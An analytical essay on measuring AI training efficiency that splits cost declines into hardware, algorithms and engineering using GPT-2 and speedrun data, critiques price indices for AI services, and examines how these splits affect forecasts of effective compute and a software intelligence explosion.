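Parallel training spreads the work over many chips, which then have to exchange results. In one version, the pipeline, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its output to the next group. Groups wait while the pipeline fills and empties. With p groups, and a batch of text cut into m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves the chips idle for this share of the time:

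idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Eight groups are idle 11% of the time when working on 56 pieces and 47% of the time when working on eight. Engineers can reduce the waiting by improving the schedule or by sending results while the chips are calculating.

Lower precision speeds up arithmetic, and going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the peak rate. It also halves the storage each number needs (Nvidia, 2022). A training run becomes less than twice as fast because developers usually keep the most sensitive parts of the calculation at higher precision.

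Failures waste time in large clusters, where some component breaks every few hours and usually stops the whole run. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which they can restart. If saving takes s minutes, the interval between checkpoints is τ, the average time between failures is M and a restart takes R, then

share of time lost ≈ s/τ + τ/(2M) + R/M

The three terms are the time spent saving checkpoints, redoing work lost in failures, and restarting. With a failure every three hours, one minute to save and ten minutes to restart, the best interval between checkpoints is about 19 minutes, and the run loses 16% of its time. Cutting the saving time to five seconds allows more frequent checkpoints and reduces the loss to 9%.

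Olmo 3, the open model whose crashes the first section described, shows how large such losses can be. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, so its normal speed of 1,960 tokens a second per H100 works out to 38% utilisation. Across all the hours of its main pretraining phase, utilisation was only 30%.

### Boundary rules

An analyst needs fixed rules for changes that could count as either engineering or something else. These rules follow from defining F as the FLOPs that the model's own calculation requires:

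| Change | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| A faster kernel for the same calculation | Engineering |
| Recalculating discarded results to save memory | Lowers utilisation, because F excludes the repeated work |
| Repeating work after a crash | Lowers utilisation, for the same reason |
| Limiting attention to nearby tokens | Algorithmic, because the model does a different calculation |
| A batch size that lets the model learn from fewer tokens | Algorithmic |
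| 8-bit training | Speed-up in a separate precision line, any extra FLOPs in the algorithmic term |
| Software that restores utilisation after a cluster grows | No gain, because U ends where it began |

The 8-bit rule needs the most care. It is best to measure K at 16 bits in every year, so that the speed-up from 8-bit training appears in U, and to report that speed-up separately from other engineering gains. Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, would instead count it as hardware, because a new chip's faster 8-bit mode makes it possible. That also works if K switches to the 8-bit peak and nobody counts the saving twice. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, double-counted in this way when he estimated that algorithmic progress reduces costs about fourfold a year.

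In Karpathy's nanochat, an open program for training small language models, the first 8-bit run took 4% less time than the 16-bit record, according to the project's *Leaderboard*, although each training step improved the model slightly less. Karpathy had also made the model larger and trained it on fewer tokens. The listed settings imply that the new run needed about 12% more FLOPs, so the chips performed about 17% more FLOPs a second. Under the rule above, the precision line improves by 17% and the algorithmic term gets 12% worse.

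The same run has a utilisation of about 58% against the 16-bit peak and 29% against the 8-bit peak. The 16-bit record was 50%. An analyst who switched to the 8-bit peak when the format changed would therefore report that engineering had become much worse, even though the run finished sooner. Precision doesn't explain all of the 17%, since larger models often use chips more fully.

### Large runs stay near 40%

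A reader of Byrnes's essay collected utilisation figures for large training projects:

| Project | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | One V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | About 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | About 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | About 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | About 32,000 H100s | 39% |

The reader wrote the list largely with an AI model, and developers have more reason to publish good figures than bad ones. But the calculation for Olmo 3 gives a similar result. The Llama 4 figure measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak. Against the 8-bit peak it would be about 20%, and comparing that with PaLM's figure could wrongly suggest that utilisation had halved.

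These figures make a large engineering gain unlikely. The highest is less than twice the lowest, and the 2025 figure is below the 2022 one. In an index for frontier training, the engineering term would be close to zero over those three years.

Byrnes compares engineers' work to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Without that work, efficiency would fall, because faster chips spend more of their time waiting for data and larger clusters spend more time communicating.

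The pipeline formula shows how this happens. Suppose a developer cuts each batch into 448 pieces and trains with eight copies of an eight-group pipeline. Each copy gets 56 pieces and is idle 11% of the time. If the developer buys seven times as many chips and runs 56 copies, each copy gets eight pieces and is idle 47% of the time, so useful work per chip falls by 40%. If engineers then eliminate the extra waiting, their work is valuable, but U only returns to its original level.

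Byrnes gives the example of a company whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% after it buys more chips, then returns to 60% through better software. Anyone who includes the growth in chips in a forecast would count the same computation twice if they also counted the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain.

A larger cluster shortens a training run. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs needs about 35 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which takes four years on 1,000 chips and three months on 16,000. The cost identity gives the same cost for both, so it doesn't capture the value of finishing sooner. To measure what the engineers contributed, an analyst would have to run the old software on the new cluster, where it might be very slow or fail completely.

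Some engineering also makes a model possible instead of making it cheaper. Byrnes points out that the original Transformer's memory needs would push utilisation towards zero on very long texts. Later designs use less memory, so developers can train on long texts at a tolerable cost. A price index based on GPT-2 doesn't include this gain, because GPT-2 processed only short passages.

Byrnes expects the gains to depend heavily on the starting point. For a fixed machine and training method, he guesses that optimisation could save a factor of 20 compared with a hasty first version, but perhaps only a factor of 3 compared with one that engineers have already worked on for months. These estimates are weak evidence because he has no experience of training language models. His argument that such gains have a ceiling is stronger, because it rests on the limits on utilisation and on the number of bits.

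### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that keeps both the hardware and the target fixed. Contestants use eight H100s and race to train a model with about 124 million active parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Karpathy's 2024 program took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain, according to METR (2026).

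Since the machine's price and peak rate don't change, the whole gain must come from lower F or higher U. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach used AI models to estimate each record's training FLOPs from the published logs. FLOP savings explained nearly all of the improvement, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1 from 2024 to 2026.

The 1.1 figure looks too small compared with some individual records. METR reports a 30% speed-up from FlexAttention, a library of fast attention kernels, and Byrnes cites 9% from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software the contestants use. Together these give a speed-up of about 1.4 times. But FlexAttention can also skip some pairs of tokens, so part of its gain may be a FLOP saving. Other changes may have lowered utilisation by adding many small steps to the calculation, and start-up and data loading take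 a growing share of such a short run. The 1.1 is then the net effect of gains and losses in utilisation.

The 1.1-fold engineering gain could also be wrong. With a 31-fold speed-up, it implies that FLOPs fell 28-fold. If they fell 22-fold instead, the engineering gain was 1.4-fold.

The 2024 program left limited room for improvement because it already had fused kernels and FlashAttention. If it trained on nearly 10 billion tokens in its 45 minutes, its utilisation was about 35%, so even perfect engineering could not have tripled its speed at the same precision.

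Gundlach's rate of algorithmic progress, about 1.6-fold a year, averages a gain of roughly 30-fold over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026, although contestants made that gain in less than two years. Over the contest alone, FLOPs fell about sixfold a year. The slower rate is more sensible as a long-run average, because early contestants mostly imported methods that researchers had published since 2019. By METR's classification, imported ideas produced a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas 3-fold and new ideas 1.6-fold.

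The contest is a poor guide to engineering at the frontier. All eight chips sit in one machine, so contestants don't have to connect thousands of chips or recover from frequent failures. They can also tune their code to one model size. Gundlach notes that the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, doesn't expect some of the innovations to work for larger models. In the contest's other track, which uses a model nearly three times as large, the gap between time saved and FLOPs saved was wider.

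Frontier developers also have good reason to pursue small engineering gains that no contestant would find worth the effort. METR (2026) estimates in a later study that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A record run costs 57 cents at $24 an hour for the machine, so a 1% improvement saves about half a cent. On a $50 million run, it would save $500,000.

Parker Whitfill's earlier analysis found much larger engineering gains. METR reports the result as a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware since GPT-2's original training, with a FLOP saving of roughly 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year. Over seven years, that saving compounds to between 27-fold and 41-fold, so faster execution accounts for the remaining factor of 17 to 26.

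Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of baseline. METR lists the move to 16-bit arithmetic among Whitfill's gains. On an H100, the ordinary 32-bit peak is 67 trillion operations a second, about a fifteenth of the 16-bit peak, so an old 32-bit program would run very slowly on it. The speedrun started in 2024, long after the move to 16-bit arithmetic. METR compares the 707-fold figure with Gundlach's cost reduction of about 75-fold, but Gundlach's figure includes cheaper hardware and ends in 2024.

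### A three-part index for GPT-2

GPT-2 allows a longer comparison because Karpathy has twice recorded the cost of matching it. Gundlach's breakdown of the fall in cost from 2019 to 2024 used too high a peak rate for the H100 (see the first section). Nvidia's data sheet (2024) confirms that the advertised 16-bit rate assumes sparsity and that the rate without it is half as high, so the correct peak is about 989 trillion operations a second.

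The 2024 run took 24 hours, according to 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. It used eight H100s, so the $672 cost works out to $3.50 per chip-hour. For the January 2026 run, nanochat's leaderboard lists 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 10,949 seconds. At about $3 per chip-hour, the cost of that run matches Karpathy's figure of $73.

| | 2019 | 2024 | January 2026 |
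|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 32 TPU v3 devices | 8 H100s | 8 H100s |
| Hours | 168 | 24 | 3.04 |
| Price per device- or chip-hour | $8 | $3.50 | $3 |
| Peak, trillion operations a second | 420 | 989 | 989 |
| FLOPs required | 9 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Utilisation | 11% | 44% | 50% |
| Cost | $43,000 | $672 | $73 |

The 2019 FLOPs assume that OpenAI trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The 2024 figure follows Gundlach's estimate that Karpathy needed about a third as many. The three parts of the index are then:

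| Cause | Cost falls by a factor of, 2019–2024 | 2024–2026 | 2019–2026 | Share of whole fall, in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.4 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 29% |
| Algorithms and data | 3.0 | 6.9 | 21 | 48% |
| Engineering | 4.0 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 24% |
| All | 64 | 9.2 | 590 | 100% |

The engineering factor up to 2024 is 4.0 here, compared with 4.5 in the first section, mainly because this calculation starts from $43,000 instead of $50,000.

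Calculating utilisation shows whether the levels are plausible, though it isn't an independent measurement of the engineering gain because it uses the same prices, times and FLOPs. The 44% for 2024 is ordinary, but the 11% for 2019 is low, given that Megatron-LM reached 30% on a single chip that year. OpenAI may have used its TPUs inefficiently, or GPT-2 may have needed more than 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

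### How many times did GPT-2 read its data?

OpenAI never published the number of passes GPT-2 made over its training text. Epoch AI's database estimates about 10.7 billion tokens per pass. It considers 12 passes the most credible single value, based on a paper that cites communication with GPT-2's creators, but uses 20 as an average over the possibilities. Another paper suggests 20 or 100. The choice changes the split up to 2024 a great deal:

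| Passes | FLOPs in 2019 | Utilisation in 2019 | Algorithms and data | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 9 × 10²⁰ | 11% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 14% | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 24% | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 118% | 32 | 0.4 |

A hundred passes can't be right, because the TPUs would have had to run faster than their peak speed. Gundlach also rejected 20 passes because it implied that engineering had got worse, but that result came from overstating the H100's peak. With the correct peak, 20 passes implies a gain of 1.9 and a more believable utilisation in 2019.

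In every row, the two factors multiply to about 12. According to the records of time and money, better algorithms, data and engineering together cut the cost about twelvefold by 2024, but the split depends on the number of passes, which only OpenAI knows. Assuming 20 passes instead of ten lowers the engineering factor for the whole period to 2026 from 4.5 to 2.1, or from 24% to 11% a year, and raises the factor for algorithms and data from 21 to 44. Byrnes's guesses for the same seven years, 2.5 for engineering and 40 for algorithms and data together, are close to the 20-pass version.

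The estimated engineering gain also depends on whether OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 TPU v3 chips or 32 devices, each containing four chips. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* cites a 2019 Reddit thread and a model card for the number, and nanochat's leaderboard describes the units as chips. Gundlach treats $8 an hour as the price of a device. If OpenAI used only 32 chips, the bill was about $10,750 and utilisation, assuming ten passes, was already 44%, which would leave no engineering gain by 2024. It is more likely that OpenAI used 32 devices, because 3DTested reports a cost of $256 an hour for GPT-2, which matches 32 devices at $8 each, but an old source could have confused the two terms.

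### After 2024

The split from 2024 to 2026 is more reliable because both runs used eight H100s and neither depends on GPT-2's history. FLOPs fell about sevenfold, while utilisation rose by only 14%, close to the speedrun's factor of 1.1. The two utilisation figures aren't fully independent, since Karpathy took many of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun code. The 2024 and 2026 targets also differ slightly. Karpathy's 2024 model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, while the 2026 model had to beat GPT-2 on 22 benchmarks.

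The 50% utilisation figure for January 2026 is slightly too high, because nanochat's timer excludes evaluation and logging. A developer also pays for that time, so utilisation over the full paid time was lower.

Later records came mostly from changes other than engineering. Nanochat's table of records shows that switching the training data to the ClimbMix dataset helped cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. A few days later, changes found by an autonomous AI research program brought it to 1.80 hours, or about $43, a thousandth of the 2019 cost. Small steps like these are hard to measure on a benchmark. When Karpathy repeated the ClimbMix run seven times with identical settings, three of the models scored below GPT-2.

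## Do falling prices for AI services reveal falling training costs?

Most existing indices of AI prices cover services, because service prices are public and few developers disclose what they spent on training. The indices track list prices per million tokens for customers who use a model through an API, the interface that connects a customer's software to the provider's machines. These prices have fallen between 1.7-fold and 16-fold a year, depending on the index. They are a poor guide to training costs, because a provider can cut the price of a service without anyone finding a cheaper way to train the model.

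### What a task costs to serve

A formula like the cost identity shows where the two can part. Let S be the price of one task, such as answering a question:

S = (1 + m) × T × 2N × P / (K × U)

Here m is the provider's margin over its computing cost, T is the number of tokens the task takes, and N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, with each parameter requiring about two operations. P and K are the hourly price and peak speed of an accelerator, as before, and U is utilisation while serving customers. Training takes about 6ND FLOPs, where D is the number of training tokens. Cheaper chips and smaller models therefore affect both the service price and the training cost, but m and T affect only the former and D only the latter.

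Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, performs exactly as well as one with 50 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The smaller model takes 25% more computation to train but half as much to serve. A developer who expects many customers will choose it, so the service price can halve while the training cost rises by a quarter.

Distillation has a similar effect. Epoch AI cites it as a leading example of how small models come to match older, larger ones. The small model is cheap to serve, but its price doesn't reveal the cost of training the larger model whose outputs it learned from.

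Margins would matter less in a perfectly competitive market, but prices for AI services could still fall without training costs falling, because training is a fixed cost. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Software Eating the World?* that in such a market the price of AI services falls at the same rate as the price of the underlying capital, so one can stand in for the other. But if a model costs $100 million to train and serves 100 trillion tokens, each million tokens has to contribute $1 towards training. If it serves ten times as many, 10 cents is enough, and competition can push the price down although training costs as much as before. Companies that host open-weight models, which anyone can download, pay nothing for training, so competition pushes their prices towards the cost of serving alone.

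### An index of about 500 models

Zhu collected 21,024 monthly list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived copies of pricing pages. Each price is for a mix of three input tokens to every output token. Zhu then estimated capability from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using an S-shaped formula much like the one used for the Epoch Capabilities Index. About 500 models have both a price and a capability estimate. To build the index, Zhu regressed log price on capability and time dummies. The slope on capability measures how much prices rise with capability. Zhu ran the regression in rolling 13-month windows and added up the latest monthly price change from each window.

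From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. A matched-model index fell by only 0.07 a year, or 7%. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but their average capability also rose, by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months. This gain was worth 0.58 a year at the regression's price for capability, and subtracting the 0.07 rise in list prices gives the index's fall of 0.51.

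Half of the fall happened in two months, February and September 2025, when strong, cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. In those months, models already on sale moved the index by at most 0.002, which is why a matched-model index misses the fall. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, so the annual rate is an average over a year of fast decline and half a year of no decline.

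An earlier version of the study ran to August 2026 and reported 0.73 a year. August was the only month for which Zhu took prices from live pages instead of archived ones, and the live pages listed different models. The 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero. Most of August's apparent fall therefore came from the change of source, so Zhu dropped the month.

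The index has no sales weights, because providers don't publish sales. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, a simpler version of the index fell about 7-fold in 2025 without weights and 22-fold when weighted by tokens. The sample is small and unusual, but it suggests that an unweighted index could greatly understate how much prices fell for the services people bought.

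### Why the right ranking is not enough

The rate also depends on how an analyst handles errors in the capability estimates, and on which benchmarks connect the older models to the newer ones. Zhu used ten of these anchor benchmarks, then recalculated everything without the six that an audit had flagged:

| Treatment of errors in capability | Annual log fall, all ten anchors | Without the six flagged anchors |
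|---|---|---|
| Draw random values from each model's plausible range | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the average for similar models | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.71) |
| Treat the estimates as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Zhu chose the random draws before seeing the results. With all ten anchors, these draws give the slowest fall because they don't depend on price, which weakens the measured link between price and capability. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right, so the range from 0.34 to 0.89 is a better summary than 0.51.

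Removing the six anchors left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. An invented example shows how the price index can change anyway. In the first month, model A costs $1 and model B costs $4. In the second, a new model C, better than both, costs $4. Two capability scales agree on the order but not on the gaps:

| | A | B | C | One more unit multiplies the price by | C's implied price in the first month | Fall in price |
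|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | $16 | 75% |
| Second scale | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | $8 | 50% |

C is one unit better than B on both scales, but a unit is worth less on the second. Multiplying every gap by the same number would be harmless, because the slope would shrink in proportion, but increasing some gaps relative to others causes problems.

Something similar happened in Zhu's data. When the estimates were treated as exact, removing the anchors cut the median slope, and so the value assigned to a given improvement, by about half, from 1.00 to 0.48. The models' total gain in capability barely changed, going from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations.

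The audit could test nine of the ten anchor benchmarks for bias by release year. On six of them, models of equal estimated capability scored differently depending on when they were released. Leaked test questions would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between generations of models. The models' own developers had reported 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

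Ho and colleagues' estimate of the fall in F has the same weakness. They compare the yearly gain of the most capable models with the gain from extra computation among Llama models, which are older and mostly weaker. Stretching the top of the scale would therefore raise the estimate without changing any model's rank.

### The cheapest way to reach a score

A buyer who only needs a certain score can ignore most of the models in Zhu's index. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study, which found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In one example, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that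 score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

A 13-fold fall is 2.56 in logs, five times Zhu's rate. Tracking only the cheapest model explains little of the gap, at least in Zhu's data. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by 0.46 a year in logs, slightly slower than the full index. Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84, still 1.7 less than the 13-fold fall.

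The difference in dates doesn't explain much either. Roodman and Bye's data start earlier, and Zhu's index was flat in 2026, but the 725-fold fall took place almost entirely within the period Zhu covers.

The age of the target probably matters more. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. Zhu's two thresholds were not new, since 14 models already passed one and 7 passed the other in January 2025. An earlier Epoch AI study of prices per token, which also followed the cheapest model to reach a milestone, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

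Measuring the price per question instead of per token can make the decline look larger or smaller. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token and uses a fifth of the tokens, the cost per question falls 50-fold, but if it uses five times as many tokens, the cost only halves. The Epoch AI study uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit, so its results include any savings from using fewer tokens.

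Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, but the results ranged from a fall of 0.48 a year to a rise of 0.79, and none was distinguishable from zero. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch AI study. As a result, nobody can yet say how much of the gap comes from pricing tasks and how much from choosing new targets.

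The early plunge in prices is the least informative about training costs, because a shrinking premium lowers m without changing F. Nils H. Lehr, a reader of the summary, raised the related objection that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are paying for some of the fall. A constant subsidy would lower prices without making them fall faster, so subsidies affect the rate of decline only if they have grown.

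### Taking hardware out of the price

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, try to estimate algorithmic progress from service prices. They combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to calculate the cost of running the whole test. They then estimated how the cost of achieving a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

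The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Meanwhile, the cost of running the highest-scoring model at the time rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

For open-weight models alone, prices fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues expect competition between hosts to keep margins on these models low. They divided the price falls by 1.43 to allow for hardware getting 30% cheaper a year, and interpreted the remaining factor of about 3 as algorithmic progress. This factor is close to the usual estimate for pretraining, but the similarity does not necessarily confirm that estimate.

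The result depends heavily on which models they kept:

| Annual fall in cost after removing hardware, open-weight models | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Only models that no earlier model had beaten | 3.2× (90% interval 1.5–6.8) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| All models | 0.85× (0.4–1.7) | 1.9× (1.0–3.6) |

A factor of 0.85 means that costs rose. Gundlach and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that sensible buyers choose the cheapest model for their needs, and that developers of the other models may have had other aims, such as speed. But the filter removes a late model that is expensive for its score and keeps an equally wasteful early one, because there is no earlier model to compare it with. This makes the fall look steeper than it was.

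Their estimate of the effect of competition also has a problem. They measure the effect of shrinking margins by dividing the price fall for closed models by the price fall for open-weight ones. If we substitute their figures for all models for those for closed ones, the ratio is 1.15 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. A provider charges the same price per token whichever test a customer runs, so a change in its margin should affect both ratios about equally. The difference may be noise, or closed models may have become more efficient at mathematics.

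Even if the factor of 3 is right, it includes several things besides F, such as more efficient serving. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of peak capacity did about 1.8 times as much work. That figure is from November 2026, and some of the gain may come from chips with better memory. If serving improved as fast in 2024 and 2025, everything else would account for only a 1.8-fold fall.

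The hardware adjustment also uses a long-run trend rather than the prices hosts paid. H100 rents fell for most of 2025, and if they fell faster than the trend, the residual includes the extra saving. It also includes any change in hosts' margins.

Part of the remainder comes from the move to smaller models. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation and better data as algorithmic progress, which is reasonable for explaining why services got cheaper. But training a small model for longer adds to the residual while raising F, as in the example of the 50-billion-parameter model. The agreement with estimates for pretraining could easily be a coincidence.

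### Deflating the whole market

National accountants need a price index that averages across the market, not the price of the cheapest model. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) built such an index for the OECD in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 80% in two years. They also found that about 30% of the models offering the best quality for their price were replaced every month. At that pace, only about an eighth of them would remain after six months, so an index that followed a fixed set of models would soon lose most of its sample.

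An update, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, estimates that prices for text models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. That is somewhat faster than Zhu's main estimate but within Zhu's range. The cost of using AI could still rise while the price per token falls, according to the update, because AI agents use far more tokens per task.

The OECD index is meant to adjust for hidden reasoning tokens, which customers pay for but don't see. According to the OECD's methodological note, *AIKoD data*, it multiplies the output price by the ratio of visible tokens to all output tokens. If a model produces 900 hidden tokens for every 100 visible ones, this ratio is 0.1, which would reduce the model's measured price to a tenth. The correct multiplier is 10, because customers pay for 1,000 tokens to get 100 visible ones. The ratio may be inverted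 only in the note, but if it is also inverted in the calculation, the index falls too fast as reasoning models spread.

Korinek and McKelvey measure how much AI the American economy produces, counting both services and newly trained models, so they need a price index for each. For services, they track the lowest price within each of several capability tiers, which fell 35-fold a year per token. Answers also got about 2.2 times longer each year, so they adjust the figure to a 16-fold fall. Each new tier enters the index in its second month, so the index keeps adding newly reached capability levels, whose prices fall fastest in Roodman and Bye's results.

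For training, they multiply the growth in computing capacity by the roughly threefold yearly gain from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, then compare the result with their spending figures to get an implied price index. The index fell about 3.7-fold in 2025, with a factor of 1.3 from chips and 2.8 from algorithms. It is close to the index that the cost identity describes, with utilisation held constant. They also hold the rent of each type of chip constant, so the factor of 1.3 comes only from the move to newer chips.

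Prices for AI services are estimated to fall more than four times as much in a year as training prices. The two rates come from different kinds of evidence, and the training rate leaves out progress in post-training, so the true gap could be smaller. But a forecaster who used the service rate for training would be assuming that there is no gap.

The choice of price index also affects how large the AI economy appears. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) report that quality-adjusted AI production grew by over 2,000% a year, and name algorithmic progress as the largest cause. In their full paper, the output of AI services grew about 39-fold in 2025. If Zhu's 0.51 replaced their 16-fold fall in prices, the same spending would imply only fourfold growth. Their calculation also relies on providers' margins staying the same, because it divides spending estimated from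 computing costs by an index of selling prices.

An objection on the economics blog Conversable Economist is that such adjustments measure what producers make, not what buyers think it is worth. More capable AI may be very valuable up to a point and add little after that, so 20 times as much capability need not mean 20 times as much value. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. They calculate that the measured improvement would have added 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of it had passed into final output, and they treat these figures as upper bounds. The same objection applies to dividing training spending by a training price index and calling the result real investment.

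A hedonic index partly accounts for buyers, because its slope reflects what the market charges for extra capability. In Zhu's main estimate, one more standard deviation of capability was associated with a price 2.2 times as high in the first 13-month window, but only 1.6 times as high in the last. Buyers may have come to care less about extra capability, or stronger models may have become cheaper to serve.

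## How do forecasts change with the way progress is divided?

Most forecasts of AI progress multiply three growth rates: spending on training, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from the growth in the computation used to train deep-learning models, which was fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. They attribute a factor of 1.4 to better hardware, which leaves 3.57 for higher spending. With algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year, the effective compute of the largest models grows by a factor of

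3.57 × 1.4 × 2.8 = 14 a year

Two forecasters who agree on the product of the components but divide it differently will make the same prediction as long as every component keeps its old rate. They will disagree once a component's rate changes, for example because investors stop paying for larger runs.

### The time to a thousandfold rise

If training computation grows by a factor of c a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, an N-fold rise in effective compute takes

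years = ln N / (ln c + ln a)

By Ho and colleagues' average estimate of how capability responds to computation, a 1,000-fold rise adds about 28 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, one and a half times the gap between GPT-4o and o3. The table gives the years it takes:

| Algorithmic gain a year | Computation grows fivefold a year | Spending is flat, computation per dollar grows 1.4-fold | Computation is frozen |
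|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 3.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |
| 3-fold | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The slowest rate is Hans Gundlach's estimate for models that match GPT-2. The threefold rate is typical of estimates based on pretraining loss, and the tenfold rate, the fastest, is Anson Ho's best guess for all of training. Switching from the slowest rate to the fastest changes the forecast by a factor of 1.9 if computation grows fivefold a year, and by a factor of 4.9 if computation stays constant.

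### Counting the same growth twice

The fivefold annual growth in training computation already includes the gain from better chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a forecaster who counted the hardware gain twice would get 21-fold growth a year instead of 15-fold, and would predict the 1,000-fold rise in 2.3 years instead of 2.6.

Counting engineering as algorithmic progress distorts forecasts more. In the GPT-2 index, better algorithms and data cut the cost 21-fold over seven years, and engineering cut it another 4.5-fold. Suppose a forecaster projects these rates forward for a developer whose stock of chips has stopped growing. Algorithms and data alone would take 15.9 years to deliver a 1,000-fold gain. Including engineering shortens this to 10.6 years, but that forecast can't be right, because utilisation is already about 50% and can at most double.

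Scale-dependent methods cause a double count that is harder to spot, because part of their measured gain came from the growth in computation itself. Forethought's doubling time is seven months for developers who kept up with the largest runs and 13 months for a fixed scale, so a 1,000-fold gain takes 5.8 years at the first rate and 10.8 years at the second. A forecast that assumes scaling has stopped should use the slower rate, though even that is probably too fast for developers who already use Transformers.

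A halt could also slow the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. If research computation stayed flat for two years in which it would otherwise have grown ninefold, then by this formula progress would end the period at 37% of the pace it would have reached. A freeze that exempted experiments would avoid this slowdown, so a forecaster has to know whether a proposed freeze covers them.

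### The returns to research

Progress on a fixed stock of chips could still accelerate if AI systems did the research. Better algorithms would let the same chips do more research, which would find more improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many models of this loop depend on one number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

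When growth is measured in logs, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of research input raises efficiency by more than the next doubling requires. The result is a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without any growth in computation or human staff. Progress slows if r is below 1, because each round of improvement adds less research input than the next round needs.

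In the simplest version of these models, AI does all the research, and twice as much research at a given moment produces twice the progress. Once efficiency has risen by a factor of A, its growth rate is then

g = g₀ × A^(1 − 1/r)

where g₀ is the rate at the start. Beginning at threefold a year, a 1,000-fold gain takes 3.7 years if r is 1.2, 6.3 years if r is 1 and 16.8 years if r is 0.8. The frozen-computation column in the table above therefore corresponds to an r of exactly 1.

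Any error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress causes an error in r. If research input has grown 2.5-fold a year, r is 0.5 if algorithms have improved 1.6-fold a year, 1.2 if threefold and 2.5 if tenfold. An r of 0.5 implies a fizzle, and an r of 2.5 implies a rapid explosion.

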